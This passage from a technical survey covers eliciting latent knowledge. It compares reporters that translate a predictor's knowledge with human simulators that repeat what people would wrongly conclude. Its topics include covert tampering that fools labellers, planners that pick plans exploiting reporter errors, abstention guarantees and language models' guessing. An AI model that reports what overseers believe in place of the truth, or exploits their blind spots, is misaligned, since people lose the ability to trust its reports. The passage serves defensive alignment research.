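One proposal is to treat a scene as suspicious if a short sequence of actions would expose tampering. But more thorough tampering takes longer to undo. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, tampering for 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to reverse. Exposing 200 steps of tampering therefore takes 10 steps, while exposing 2,100 steps of tampering takes 200. Since tampering with an untouched vault takes fewer than 200 steps, the test would rate the most heavily tampered vault as safer than the untouched one.

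Two recent methods for language models try to obtain labels that an ordinary reviewer could not provide. *Split Personality Training* (2026) aims to train an honest persona inside a model. An outside model writes the training data after being shown a biased and an unbiased set of instructions and told which response came from each. A reviewer who saw only the responses would lack this information, so the trained model can no longer fit the data by simulating that reviewer, though it can still do so by simulating somebody who has seen both sets of instructions.

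*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, conditions it on that quality, and aims to draw on the model's knowledge of an "ideal" evaluator during deployment. The Alignment Research Center had considered a related proposal that used a series of increasingly careful evaluators. It worried that the model would learn how the labels were produced, and behave badly when asked about an evaluator better than any in the data. A version-space reporter that kept both this rule and the truthful one would abstain whenever the two predicted different answers from the ideal evaluator.

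### What a certificate from human labels measures

A certified error rate depends on the same labels, so it bounds how often a reporter disagrees with people. Suppose a builder tests two reporters on 300 random scenes, three of which are covert thefts. The human simulator agrees with people's labels every time, which certifies an error rate of at most 0.99% at 95% confidence. The direct translator disagrees on the three thefts, which certifies a rate of at most 2.6%. A builder with a target of 1% would accept the simulator and reject the translator, although the translator made no mistakes.

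Random labelling errors do less harm. If people mislabel 5% of scenes at random, a reporter with a true error rate of 2% appears wrong 6.8% of the time, so the certificate overstates the reporter's error rate.

Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability, behaves similarly. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argue in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* that sets built from noisy labels still contain the true answer as often as intended, unless the noise is adversarially designed. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that label noise can make the sets contain the true answer more or less often than intended. Covert tampering is close to the adversarial case, because people's mistakes coincide with the simulator's.

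A builder can correct for this only by knowing how often people are fooled. Every wrong answer either differs from the person's label or matches a wrong label. The true error rate is therefore at most the rate of disagreement plus the share of wrong labels among the answered questions. If that share is 1%, the simulator's certificate of 0.99% becomes a valid bound of about 2%. But nobody can measure that share, because the wrong labels come from thefts that nobody noticed.

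### A class rich enough to contain the translator

Even with perfect labels, the translator has to be in the class. A builder could ensure this by admitting every possible rule, but the reporter could then only repeat labels it has already seen, which is trivial abstention. The toy vault has eight scenes, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them all, and three labels leave 32 of these. For each of the other five scenes, 16 of the 32 give "yes" and 16 give "no", so the reporter abstains on all five. Vidal's lecture note *Unbiased Learner* states the general result that, on every unseen example, exactly half the surviving hypotheses give each answer.

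A compromise is to admit only rules that fit into a computer program of limited length. If the limit is too low, the class excludes the translator. If it is somewhat higher than necessary, the class also includes faulty copies that reverse the translator's answer in a few scenes, because these can be nearly as short as the original. For example, a copy can compute a 27-bit fingerprint of each scene and reverse the answer whenever the fingerprint has one particular value. There are 134 million possible fingerprints, so with a million labelled scenes, the chance that any of them shares a new scene's fingerprint is below 1%. For over 99% of new scenes, some faulty copy therefore fits every label but disagrees with the translator, so the reporter abstains.

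The human simulator has faulty copies too. Let *S* be the length of the simulator, *T* the length of the translator, and *p* the extra length of a faulty copy. If *T* is greater than *S* + *p*, the reporter behaves as follows.

| Longest program allowed | Rules that fit the labels | Result for new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| From *S* to *S* + *p* | The simulator and perhaps a few others | The reporter may call a covert theft safe |
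| From *S* + *p* to *T* | The simulator, its faulty copies and others | The reporter almost always abstains |
| *T* or more | All of these and the translator | The reporter almost always abstains |

The simulator's faulty copies reduce coverage to almost nothing before the length limit is high enough to admit the translator. A length limit can make the reporter both truthful and useful only if the translator is at most about *p* bits longer than the shortest rule that fits the labels.

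Christiano and colleagues give a case where this is unlikely. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, the predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are on in each large block, and think in terms of objects that move and collide. The translator must store the full pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The simulator stores only how people expect objects to behave, so its length grows more slowly, and it is shorter than the translator when the objects are large enough.

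Christiano and colleagues set aside reporters that answer correctly "unless the year is 2022, in which case say 'banana'", because they expect regularisation, which makes training favour simpler models, to deal with them. A version-space learner treats all the rules in its class equally, so such a reporter, if it fits every label from before 2022, would make the learner abstain on every question during that year. A learner that prefers short rules would avoid this, but it would answer according to the shortest rule, which may be the simulator.

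A class can also be small because the builder knows something about the translator's form. If the translator is a weighted sum of 4,000 activations, a class of weighted sums contains it and leaves out the faulty copies. Then 4,000 noise-free measurements of its value are enough. But the builder needs evidence about the predictor's internals to know that the translator has this form, evidence that people's labels for scenes do not provide.

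### Requiring several reporters to agree

Nobody can enumerate all the rules in a large class, so a builder might train several reporters and have the system answer only when they agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four language models from different families. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all four agreed on 85% of questions and were right on 99.5% of those. On the harder OlympiadBench, they agreed on 53.4% and were right on 92.5% of those. On the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest, they agreed on ten of 30 problems and got all ten right, although ten correct answers are only enough to certify an error rate below 26%.

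Agreement was much less reliable on two other tests. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, 23% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, 30% were wrong. The models shared some of their errors, so all four could agree on a wrong answer. If a version space contains the true rule, its rules cannot all agree on a wrong answer, but a sample of four rules may not include the true one.

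The Alignment Research Center rejected a proposal to train many reporters and select those that agree with the rest. It argued that this can help only if some of the reporters are already direct translators, and that producing even one would solve most of the problem. If training tends to produce human simulators, selecting for agreement favours the simulators even when there are a few translators.

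Christiano and colleagues use disagreement differently in their advice for a practical emergency, which is to train a varied set of reporters and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails later has most likely failed by simulating people, so a lone reporter that warns of something people would have missed is worth believing. They add that this reasoning does not hold if any reporter is optimised to raise alarms or to be different for its own sake.

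With this veto rule, one translator among 100 reporters is enough. If each training run has a 1% chance of producing a translator, 100 independent runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and 300 runs have a 95% chance. But if the training method always produces the simulator, the chance is zero for any number of runs.

Some entrants for the ELK prize proposed hiding a random part of the predictor's activations from each reporter, in the hope that some reporters could translate but not simulate. The Alignment Research Center answered that this fails if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose the translator needs 100,000 activations and the simulator needs 100 others. Even with the best choice of how many to hide, only about one reporter in 2,700 would have every activation it needs to translate but not every one it needs to simulate, so a builder would have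 to train thousands of reporters to expect one translator. If each of 2,700 reporters also raised a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless scenes, independently of the others, at least one would raise a false alarm in 93% of those scenes.

### False translations that fit the labels

The candidates so far have been one translator and many versions of the simulator, but a reporter can also read the predictor's internal state and misinterpret it. Suppose the predictor has a million yes-or-no variables, and a translation treats one of them as meaning "the diamond is in the room". If each unrelated variable has a 50% chance of matching each label, about 1,000 of them will match all of the first ten labels, and probably none will match all of the first 30. If a translation can combine variables in any way that takes up to 1,000 bits to describe, ruling out the translations that match by coincidence takes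 roughly 1,000 labels.

More labels do not rule out a reporter that reads a variable matching the truth in every scene people can judge. For example, the predictor may contain a variable for what the owner believes about the diamond. A reporter that reads this variable accurately translates part of the predictor's state, but it gives the same answers as the human simulator. *Two challenges for ELK* raises the related difficulty of distinguishing a model's beliefs from its other representations. The predictor might, for instance, represent what would have happened to the diamond if a thief had not come.

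False translations reduce a version-space reporter's coverage, because it abstains when they disagree with the right one. A learner that picks a single translation may pick a false one and answer wrongly.

### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues prove a limit that does not depend on a particular learning rule. They model the world as a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects and extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. A question names a variable Y, and an answer gives a value for it. Developers observe some variables but not others, which are called latent, and the reward can depend only on the observed ones.

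A training strategy consists of this reward, a way to sample data from a limited set of training distributions, and a learning algorithm. An agent is *robustly capable* on those distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward on each. It is *honest* if every answer it gives is the value it considers most probable, given its observations and its model of the world.

An honest answer can be false. For example, a football referee who relies on linesmen will make an honest but wrong call when they are mistaken, even if they are right 99% of the time. But if an agent is capable enough and observes enough to determine Y, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Developers could then encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, if they could always recognise them.

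In practice, an evaluator rewards an agent when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess. It is called a human simulator when the evaluator is a person.

The first theorem concerns an evaluator who makes *learnable* mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent can tell from what it observes that the evaluator's verdict will probably differ from the truth. If the evaluator makes such mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because giving the evaluator's wrong answer earns more reward. This is the reward version of a false label eliminating the translator. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the distribution and the agent's answer affects only its reward.

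The second theorem assumes that the evaluator is always right in training but makes mistakes on some other distribution. Its proof has four steps.

1. Consider two reward functions, one for giving the best guess about Y and one for matching the evaluator. In training, the evaluator is always right, so both functions have the same optimal policies.
2. Take an agent that is optimal for the second function on every distribution, including those outside training. On the training distributions, it is also optimal for the first.
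3. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may output this agent.
4. On a distribution where the evaluator is wrong, the agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of the honest one.

For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of pieces of code as working or broken. An agent trained on these labels could learn either to recognise broken code or to predict the engineer's verdict. Its answers would differ between the two cases only when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

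The proof is short and depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, which means that, for all the developers know, the algorithm may output either agent. The theorem does not establish how likely the simulator is. It also does not apply to an algorithm known to prefer honest agents, or to one that can tell the two apart by inspecting their internals. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes the problem of translation, and certainty is impossible even in this easier setting.

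### Whether abstention escapes the theorem

In the model, every answer is a value of some variable, so ⊥ is not a possible answer. Even if it were added, an abstaining reporter would not be honest by the paper's definition, because an honest policy gives only the most probable value. If the predictor represents a theft, the honest answer is "no", and both "yes" and ⊥ fail the definition. The version-space reporter is therefore not a counterexample.

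The outcome changes under a weaker definition that requires only that every answer other than ⊥ be the predictor's best guess. The version-space learner uses only labels, but it is not indifferent, because it always outputs the reporter that abstains when the rules disagree. This reporter is certain to meet the weaker definition if the labels are correct and the class contains the translator, but a reporter that always outputs ⊥ also meets it.

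The remaining limit is on coverage. Suppose two builders have the same class of rules and the same labels, but one wants to know where the diamond is and the other wants to know what a person would conclude from the footage. A learner that uses only the class and the labels produces the same reporter for both. For a covert theft, the right answer is "no" for the first builder and "yes" for the second, so any answer except ⊥ is wrong for one of them. A learner that must never err for either builder therefore has to abstain in every scene where their right answers differ. The consistent selective strategy does this, and the argument is a two-rule version of the proof that no other learner certain to avoid errors can cover more.

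Friedl and colleagues also list other ways to read a question, such as "Is there a value that you believe to be the case?" If the predictor gives the diamond a 60% chance of being in the room, it may have no such belief, and "I don't know" is an honest reply. In a covert theft, by contrast, the predictor may be certain that the diamond is gone, and the reporter abstains only because the labels don't settle what the question means.

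A user who sees only ⊥ cannot tell these cases apart, but a reporter could show the probability each surviving rule assigns to the diamond being in the room. If every rule gives about 60%, the predictor is uncertain. If one gives 0% and another gives 100%, the labels do not determine which rule to use, and a better predictor would not help.

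## Questions chosen by a planner or drawn from a new distribution

A search procedure, rather than random sampling, determines which questions the SmartVault's reporter receives. It proposes plans, drops those the reporter does not approve, and carries out the best of the rest. A certificate based on random questions therefore provides little assurance about the one plan the vault will carry out.

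### One false "yes" among a thousand plans

Suppose a reporter falsely calls 0.1% of plans safe. If the vault picked a plan at random, the chance of a false "yes" would be one in 1,000. If the planner searches through 1,000 independent plans, the chance that it finds at least one false "yes" is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep this chance below 1%, the error rate has to be about one in 100,000. Certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes roughly 300,000 answers without an error. A search through a million plans would raise that to 300 million.

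A false "yes" does harm only if the planner then chooses that plan. This is likely when the planner picks the plan with the best-looking footage, because faked footage can look better than any real footage. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 plans are covert thefts, and that the reporter independently approves each theft with probability 10% and each harmless plan with probability 80%. On average, it approves one theft and 792 harmless plans, so a random choice among the approved plans would be a theft about once in 800 tries. But if every theft outscores every harmless plan, the planner chooses a theft whenever the reporter approves at least one, which happens 65% of the time. With ten times as many plans and the same share of thefts, the probability is over 99.99%.

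Rejecting every plan that draws ⊥ also changes which thefts the planner finds. The search already selects plans whose footage fools people, and now those plans must also draw a "yes" from the reporter. If the reporter uses a confidence threshold, the thefts that get through are those where it gives a wrong answer with high confidence. If it answers only when all surviving rules agree, and the direct translator is among them, the only thefts left are those that the predictor itself fails to represent, so the search now favours plans that exploit the predictor's errors.

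The 63% assumes independent plans. A thousand small variations on one plan may all draw the same answer, which makes a first error less likely but lets a planner repeat any error it finds. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, tested this kind of repetition on handwritten letters. Their adversary found one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each, changing one pixel slightly each time. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters. On the adversary's test set, the error rate was 76.8%, although the network abstained only slightly more often, on 24% of images instead of 21%. (Half of that set was ordinary letters, so the 76.8% probably covers only the copies.)

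### Looking at the candidates before answering

If the labels are correct and the class contains the true rule, the consistent selective strategy of El-Yaniv and Wiener never answers incorrectly, even on inputs chosen by a planner. However, its coverage can be low, meaning that it abstains on many inputs. Suppose a single reading describes each plan, and the diamond is in danger only if the reading falls in one unknown interval. Even if people have labelled a million plans, all of them safe, the strategy must abstain on every new reading, because the danger interval could contain that reading and none of the labelled ones.

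Goldwasser and colleagues use intervals to show how unlabelled questions can help. The reporter first collects all the planner's candidates and counts how many fall in each gap between neighbouring training readings. It abstains in any gap that holds more than *k* candidates and answers "safe" in the others. The danger interval contains no training readings, so it lies inside a single gap and can cause at most *k* wrong answers.

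The planner could try to force needless abstentions by crowding many gaps. With a million candidates and *k* = 100, it can crowd fewer than 10,000 of the million gaps. If the training readings are a random sample of ordinary plans, even the 10,000 widest gaps contain only about 6% of ordinary plans. So this reporter limits both errors and needless abstentions, but it catches only a planner that uses the same weakness many times. A single theft gets through if it is the only candidate in its gap. Setting *k* to zero would stop it, but only by making the reporter abstain on every candidate.

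The general version of this idea is *PQ learning*, where P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q that of the test inputs. The learner gets *n* labelled examples from P and *n* unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a classifier *h* and a set S of inputs on which it answers. If *f* is the true rule, then with probability at least 1 − δ the output must satisfy

Pr_P[*x* ∉ S] + Pr_Q[*x* ∈ S and *h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] ≤ ε.

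The first term limits abstentions on inputs from P. No learner can guarantee the same limit for Q, because Q might consist entirely of inputs that nobody could predict. The abstention rate under Q is at most the rate under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The second term is the share of all test questions that the reporter answers wrongly, so if ε is 1% and a reporter answers only 5% of the planner's questions, up to 20% of its answers could be wrong.

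The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Fit a rule *h* to the labelled examples.
2. Look for another rule *c* that fits all the labelled examples but disagrees with *h* on more than ε*n* of the test inputs that the learner still plans to answer.
3. If there is one, abstain wherever *c* and *h* differ, and repeat step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Each round removes more than ε*n* test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the search stops, *h* is wrong on at most ε*n* of the answered test inputs, since otherwise the true rule would have qualified as *c*. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many other inputs from P.

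For a class of VC dimension *d*, the error rate on the test inputs and the rate of needless abstention are both, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√((2*d*/*n*) log₂(2*n*)) + (1/*n*) log₂(1/δ).

This holds even if an adversary who knows *h* chooses the test inputs. For a linear probe that reads 4,000 activations, reaching 1% takes about 2.6 billion labelled examples and the same number of candidate plans. The number needed grows with *d*/ε², whereas ordinary learning with a single distribution needs about *d*/ε. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this increase for every class.

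PQ learning suits a reporter because it needs labels only for the training scenes, which can be limited to scenes that people judge correctly. It also needs unlabelled test inputs, but these are easy to get because a planner generates its candidates before the vault carries any of them out. However, the class must contain the true rule, which is as hard to ensure here as it was for the earlier guarantees.

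Even when the class contains the translator, Rejectron can approve a few plans that involve theft. Suppose *h* is the human simulator, ε is 1%, and the batch contains 1,000 plans. If the translator and the simulator disagree on 60 plans, Rejectron continues until at most 10 disputed plans remain. If they disagree on only five, it may stop at once and approve all five. A planner that takes the best-looking plan may then choose one of them. If the builder instead chose at random among, say, 500 approved plans that included these five, the risk of theft would be 1%, but the builder would have to settle for a less promising plan.

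Small departures from the assumptions also substantially weaken the guarantee. Suppose the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of both training and test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can then guarantee that errors and needless abstentions both stay below √(η/8). When η is 1%, this bound is about 3.5%.

### What these guarantees cost to compute

Rejectron repeatedly has to find the rule with the fewest errors on a data set, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes of rules. Slice-and-Dice, the algorithm in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021), needs only a "reliable" learner, which makes almost no false positives but allows more false negatives. Slice-and-Dice first splits the inputs by whether *h* labels them "yes" or "no". In each group, it trains classifiers to flag test inputs but almost no training inputs,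 and abstains on whatever they flag.

Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that an efficient PQ learner yields an efficient reliable learner. This makes PQ learning hard for some familiar classes. For example, the rule for the vault's 20 sensors is a conjunction, which an ordinary learner can learn easily, but an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would solve the long-standing open problem of efficiently learning DNFs, which are rules that join several conjunctions with "or".

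*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner reject the whole test set, which is meant to reduce the computation needed. The learner must meet two conditions with high probability. If it accepts the test set, its classifier must be wrong on at most a fraction ε of test inputs. If the training and test distributions are the same, it must accept. One method calculates the average of each product of up to *k* input variables and rejects the test set if any average differs too much between the training and test data.

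The table gives running times for rules with *N* inputs. The two rows with single-input rejection come from *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026). In those rows, the target error and abstention rates are treated as constants.

| Rules | Training inputs | What the learner may reject | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with the boundary through the origin | Log-concave (Gaussians are one example) | The whole test set | Polynomial in *N*/ε |
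| Linear, with any boundary | Gaussian | The whole test set | *N*^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Combinations of a fixed number of linear rules | Log-concave | Single inputs | Polynomial in *N* |
| DNFs of size *s* | Random bits | Single inputs | *N*^O(log² *s*) |
| Monotone functions | Random bits | The whole test set | At least 2^Ω(*N*) |

All these results assume a particular training distribution, and a network's activations may not follow any of the distributions in the table. The method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues still gives a guarantee when no rule in the class is perfect, but the guarantee is weak. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of training inputs and 1% of test inputs, and the learner may abstain on 10% of ordinary inputs, their bound on wrong answers is 21% plus ε.

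Rejecting whole test sets also works poorly with a planner. The planner's plans will almost never have the same distribution as the training scenes, so a reporter could meet both conditions by rejecting every batch. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that efficient testable learners reject entire test sets after even a tiny shift. It develops learners whose abstentions increase only in proportion to the shift.

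Without an assumption about the training distribution, rejecting whole test sets is no easier than rejecting single inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert any efficient learner that rejects whole sets into one that rejects single inputs. A learner that rejects a test set has found some difference between it and the training data. The algorithm reruns the learner on smaller and smaller regions of the input space to find regions that contain mostly test inputs, and abstains there. The known hardness results therefore apply to both models, even for linear rules with a margin.

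The same paper gives an efficient PQ learner for linear rules. The learner may choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the test set. For a linear probe, such an input would be a list of activations the learner made up. A person could label it only by knowing what scene, if any, those activations represent.

### Inserted questions that arrive one at a time

Rejectron needs the whole batch in advance. A reporter that must answer questions about each plan as it arrives is closer to the setting of Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty's *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, where an adversary inserts questions among ordinary ones and abstentions are penalized only on the ordinary ones. In the vault, the ordinary questions could be about routine plans, and the inserted ones could be about plans found by an aggressive search.

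Their main algorithm assumes that the learner knows the ordinary distribution. It tracks the probability ρₖ that the rules in the version space can label *k* random ordinary inputs in all 2ᵏ possible ways. For each question, the learner computes what ρₖ would become after a "yes" label and after a "no" label. It abstains if both results are at least 60% of the current value. Otherwise, it gives the answer with the larger result, so a mistake reduces ρₖ by at least 40%. The learner starts with *k* equal to the VC dimension *d* and lowers *k* by one each time ρₖ becomes very small.

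The learner rarely abstains on ordinary questions. When both labels leave ρₖ large, the rules can often label the question and *k* random inputs in every possible way. But before moving down to *k*, the learner made it rare for the rules to label *k* + 1 inputs in every possible way.

Over *T* questions, this learner makes at most *d*² log *T* mistakes and abstains on at most 6*d* ordinary questions on average. It does not need to see the label after it abstains. With *d* = 10 and a million questions, the limits are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* lowers them to 480 mistakes and two abstentions by combining all values of *k* in one weighted sum.

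However, the learner has to know the distribution well enough to calculate ρₖ exactly. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* notes that estimating the required quantities by simple sampling would take *T*^O(*d*) samples. If the exponent were exactly *d*, this example would require 10⁶⁰ samples.

A learner that does not know the distribution does much worse. Against an adversary that plans its insertions in advance, it can keep mistakes to the order of *T*^α and abstentions on ordinary inputs to the order of *dT*^(1−α), for any 0 ≤ α < 1. The same 2026 paper on tight tradeoffs proves that no learner can improve on these bounds for every class. With *d* = 10, a million questions and α = ½, the bounds are on the order of 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 abstentions.

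The proof of a similar limit in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a million questions arrive in 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block draws its questions from its own list of 1,000 inputs, exactly one of which has the answer "yes". One block, chosen at random, is ordinary and the adversary inserts the rest, but the learner cannot tell which block is the ordinary one. If the learner abstains, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the question was ordinary. If it answers "no" before the "yes" input has appeared in that block, the chance of a mistake is also about one in 1,000. With either choice, mistakes and abstentions on ordinary questions add up to a total on the order of 1,000 over the million questions.

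In the worst case, a reporter that makes almost no mistakes must abstain so often that it is nearly useless. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* proves that, for one class with *d* = 1, an adversary can force any learner to average either at least 1/32 of a mistake or at least *T*/2 abstentions on ordinary questions. A reporter that must almost never approve a theft could therefore have to abstain on an average of 500,000 ordinary questions in a million.

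These models let the adversary choose any input but not change its label. Covert tampering breaks this restriction because the plan that hides the theft also causes the person labeling the input to label it wrongly. Montasser's learner tolerates wrong labels, but its guarantee is only relative to the rule that best fits those labels, which here is the human simulator.

### Asking a mentor before acting

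In all these settings, the reporter abstains and something else decides what to do. Another option is to ask a mentor, who chooses the action directly. In Plaut and colleagues' work on avoiding catastrophe, the number of requests depends on how much one answer reveals about later situations.

Suppose an agent guarding the vault faces a new situation each day with two possible actions, one of which destroys the diamond, and earlier days give no clue about which. If it guesses on ten days, it has a one in 1,024 chance of keeping the diamond. To protect the diamond reliably, it must ask its mentor on almost every day, so the number of requests grows in proportion to time. If the mentor follows a rule from a learnable class, and similar situations require similar actions, the share of days on which the agent asks can fall towards zero.

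The mentor needs to know how to act safely, but not where the diamond is. For example, a guard who blocks every plan they do not understand is a safe mentor. An agent that learns from this guard will be nearly as safe, but it will also block complicated plans that are harmless. The evasive reporter is limited in a similar way, because it answers only what people could judge for themselves. To approve complicated plans safely, the guard would need a way to recognise a covert theft.

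The imitator in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* works in an environment that never resets, so an early mistake can affect everything afterwards. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its models of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose there are two models, and the demonstrator can either approve or block a plan. If one model assigns approval a probability of 90% and the other 60%, the imitator approves the plan with probability 60%, blocks it with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. It asks less often as the models come to agree.

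The paper proves that if an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability is also limited with the imitator in charge. This addresses the planner's selection problem because the imitator does not search for plans that pass a filter, so a theft that no guard would think of remains improbable. The guarantee requires the demonstrator's actual policy to be among the models. The imitator also gains little from a search that could find better plans than the demonstrator's.

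*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ learning to imitators whose environment changes after training. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, adapts Rejectron to whole sequences of actions and abstains by handing control to an expert. The paper notes that Rayan and Tewari (2025) also hand control to an expert partway through a sequence but do not consider a changed environment. A handover requires an expert who can take charge, which the SmartVault's owner cannot do.

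*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, raises the question of whether training during use could work on candidate actions instead of final ones. A mentor could then correct the reporter before the vault acted on a false "yes". But the mentor can't check a plan by looking in the vault before the plan is carried out, so the mentor would have to judge it from a prediction. The agenda also lists as an open question whether an oversight method can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee a limit on the total loss in usefulness.

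## Training and testing language models that may say "I don't know"

The theory specifies when a reporter should abstain. Anyone building a reporter from a language model has to produce that behaviour with prompts or training, but the usual ways of training and grading these models encourage them to guess.

### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces such errors to both stages of training.

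In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that imitates text well will make errors even if the text contains none. They compare writing with the task of sorting strings into valid ones and errors, where half the examples come from the training text and half are random errors. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible errors. Any language model can do the sorting if we call a string valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The two error rates then satisfy

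(errors in writing) ≥ 2 × (errors in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the strings above the threshold and the share of the training text that they make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

The proof treats the two kinds of sorting error separately. The first is an invalid string that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Each such string adds at least 1/|E| to the error rate in writing but only 1/(2|E|) to the error rate in sorting. The second is a valid string with a probability below that threshold. If δ is small, the model gives the strings below the threshold about as much total probability as the training text does. Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, so the rest falls on invalid strings.

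Correct and incorrect birthdays are hard to tell apart because no pattern connects a person to a date. For such facts, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 version of the work in *Nature*, derives a lower bound on the error rate from the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If that share is 20%, with 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ, with 99% probability.

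The theorem does not rule out a model that always abstains. If the training text always gives a date, δ is 1 for such a model, and the bound is vacuous. A second stage of training could therefore replace the errors with abstentions. Kalai and colleagues argue that this rarely happens because most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even that one could rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

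On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a benchmark's scoring rule in each question. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Chow's rule is based on the same scores, apart from a change of scale.

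The *Nature* paper tested whether this would encourage developers to reduce errors. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice, and each model abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table compares the models with and without this check when the question did not mention scoring. The paper gives average scores with penalties of 0 and 1 for a wrong answer, and the other figures in the table follow from these, to within rounding.

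| Model | Right, as a share of all questions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 93% → 56% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 96% → 51% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 67% → 54% | 45% → 37% |

The check lowered every model's selective risk, but it also lowered accuracy, the figure developers usually advertise. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero penalty, where the rule was never to abstain, the models used their second attempt to pick the better answer. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the check, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher.

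Other tests found even less response to stated penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models that they could abstain and would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions came from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model with 10% wrong answers scores about −9 points per question. The contrast with SimpleQA may come partly from the questions, since a model can always work towards some answer to a mathematics problem but may have no information about an obscure date.

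*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of a stated threshold from the effect of the prompt's wording. The main test used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and 500 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should never lower it. Abstention therefore depended mainly on the format instruction and hardly on the threshold.

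The models also ignored the threshold when they did not have to estimate the probability that an answer was right. Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated that probability, and asked whether to give the answer. The average score was 0.04, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

A builder can apply the threshold outside the model instead. Moon asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was right and took the probability it gave to "yes". Moon then recalibrated that probability on labelled questions and compared it with the threshold. The table gives averages over the 12 versions.

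| Threshold | "I abstain" line: coverage | Right, among answers | External threshold: coverage | Right, among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

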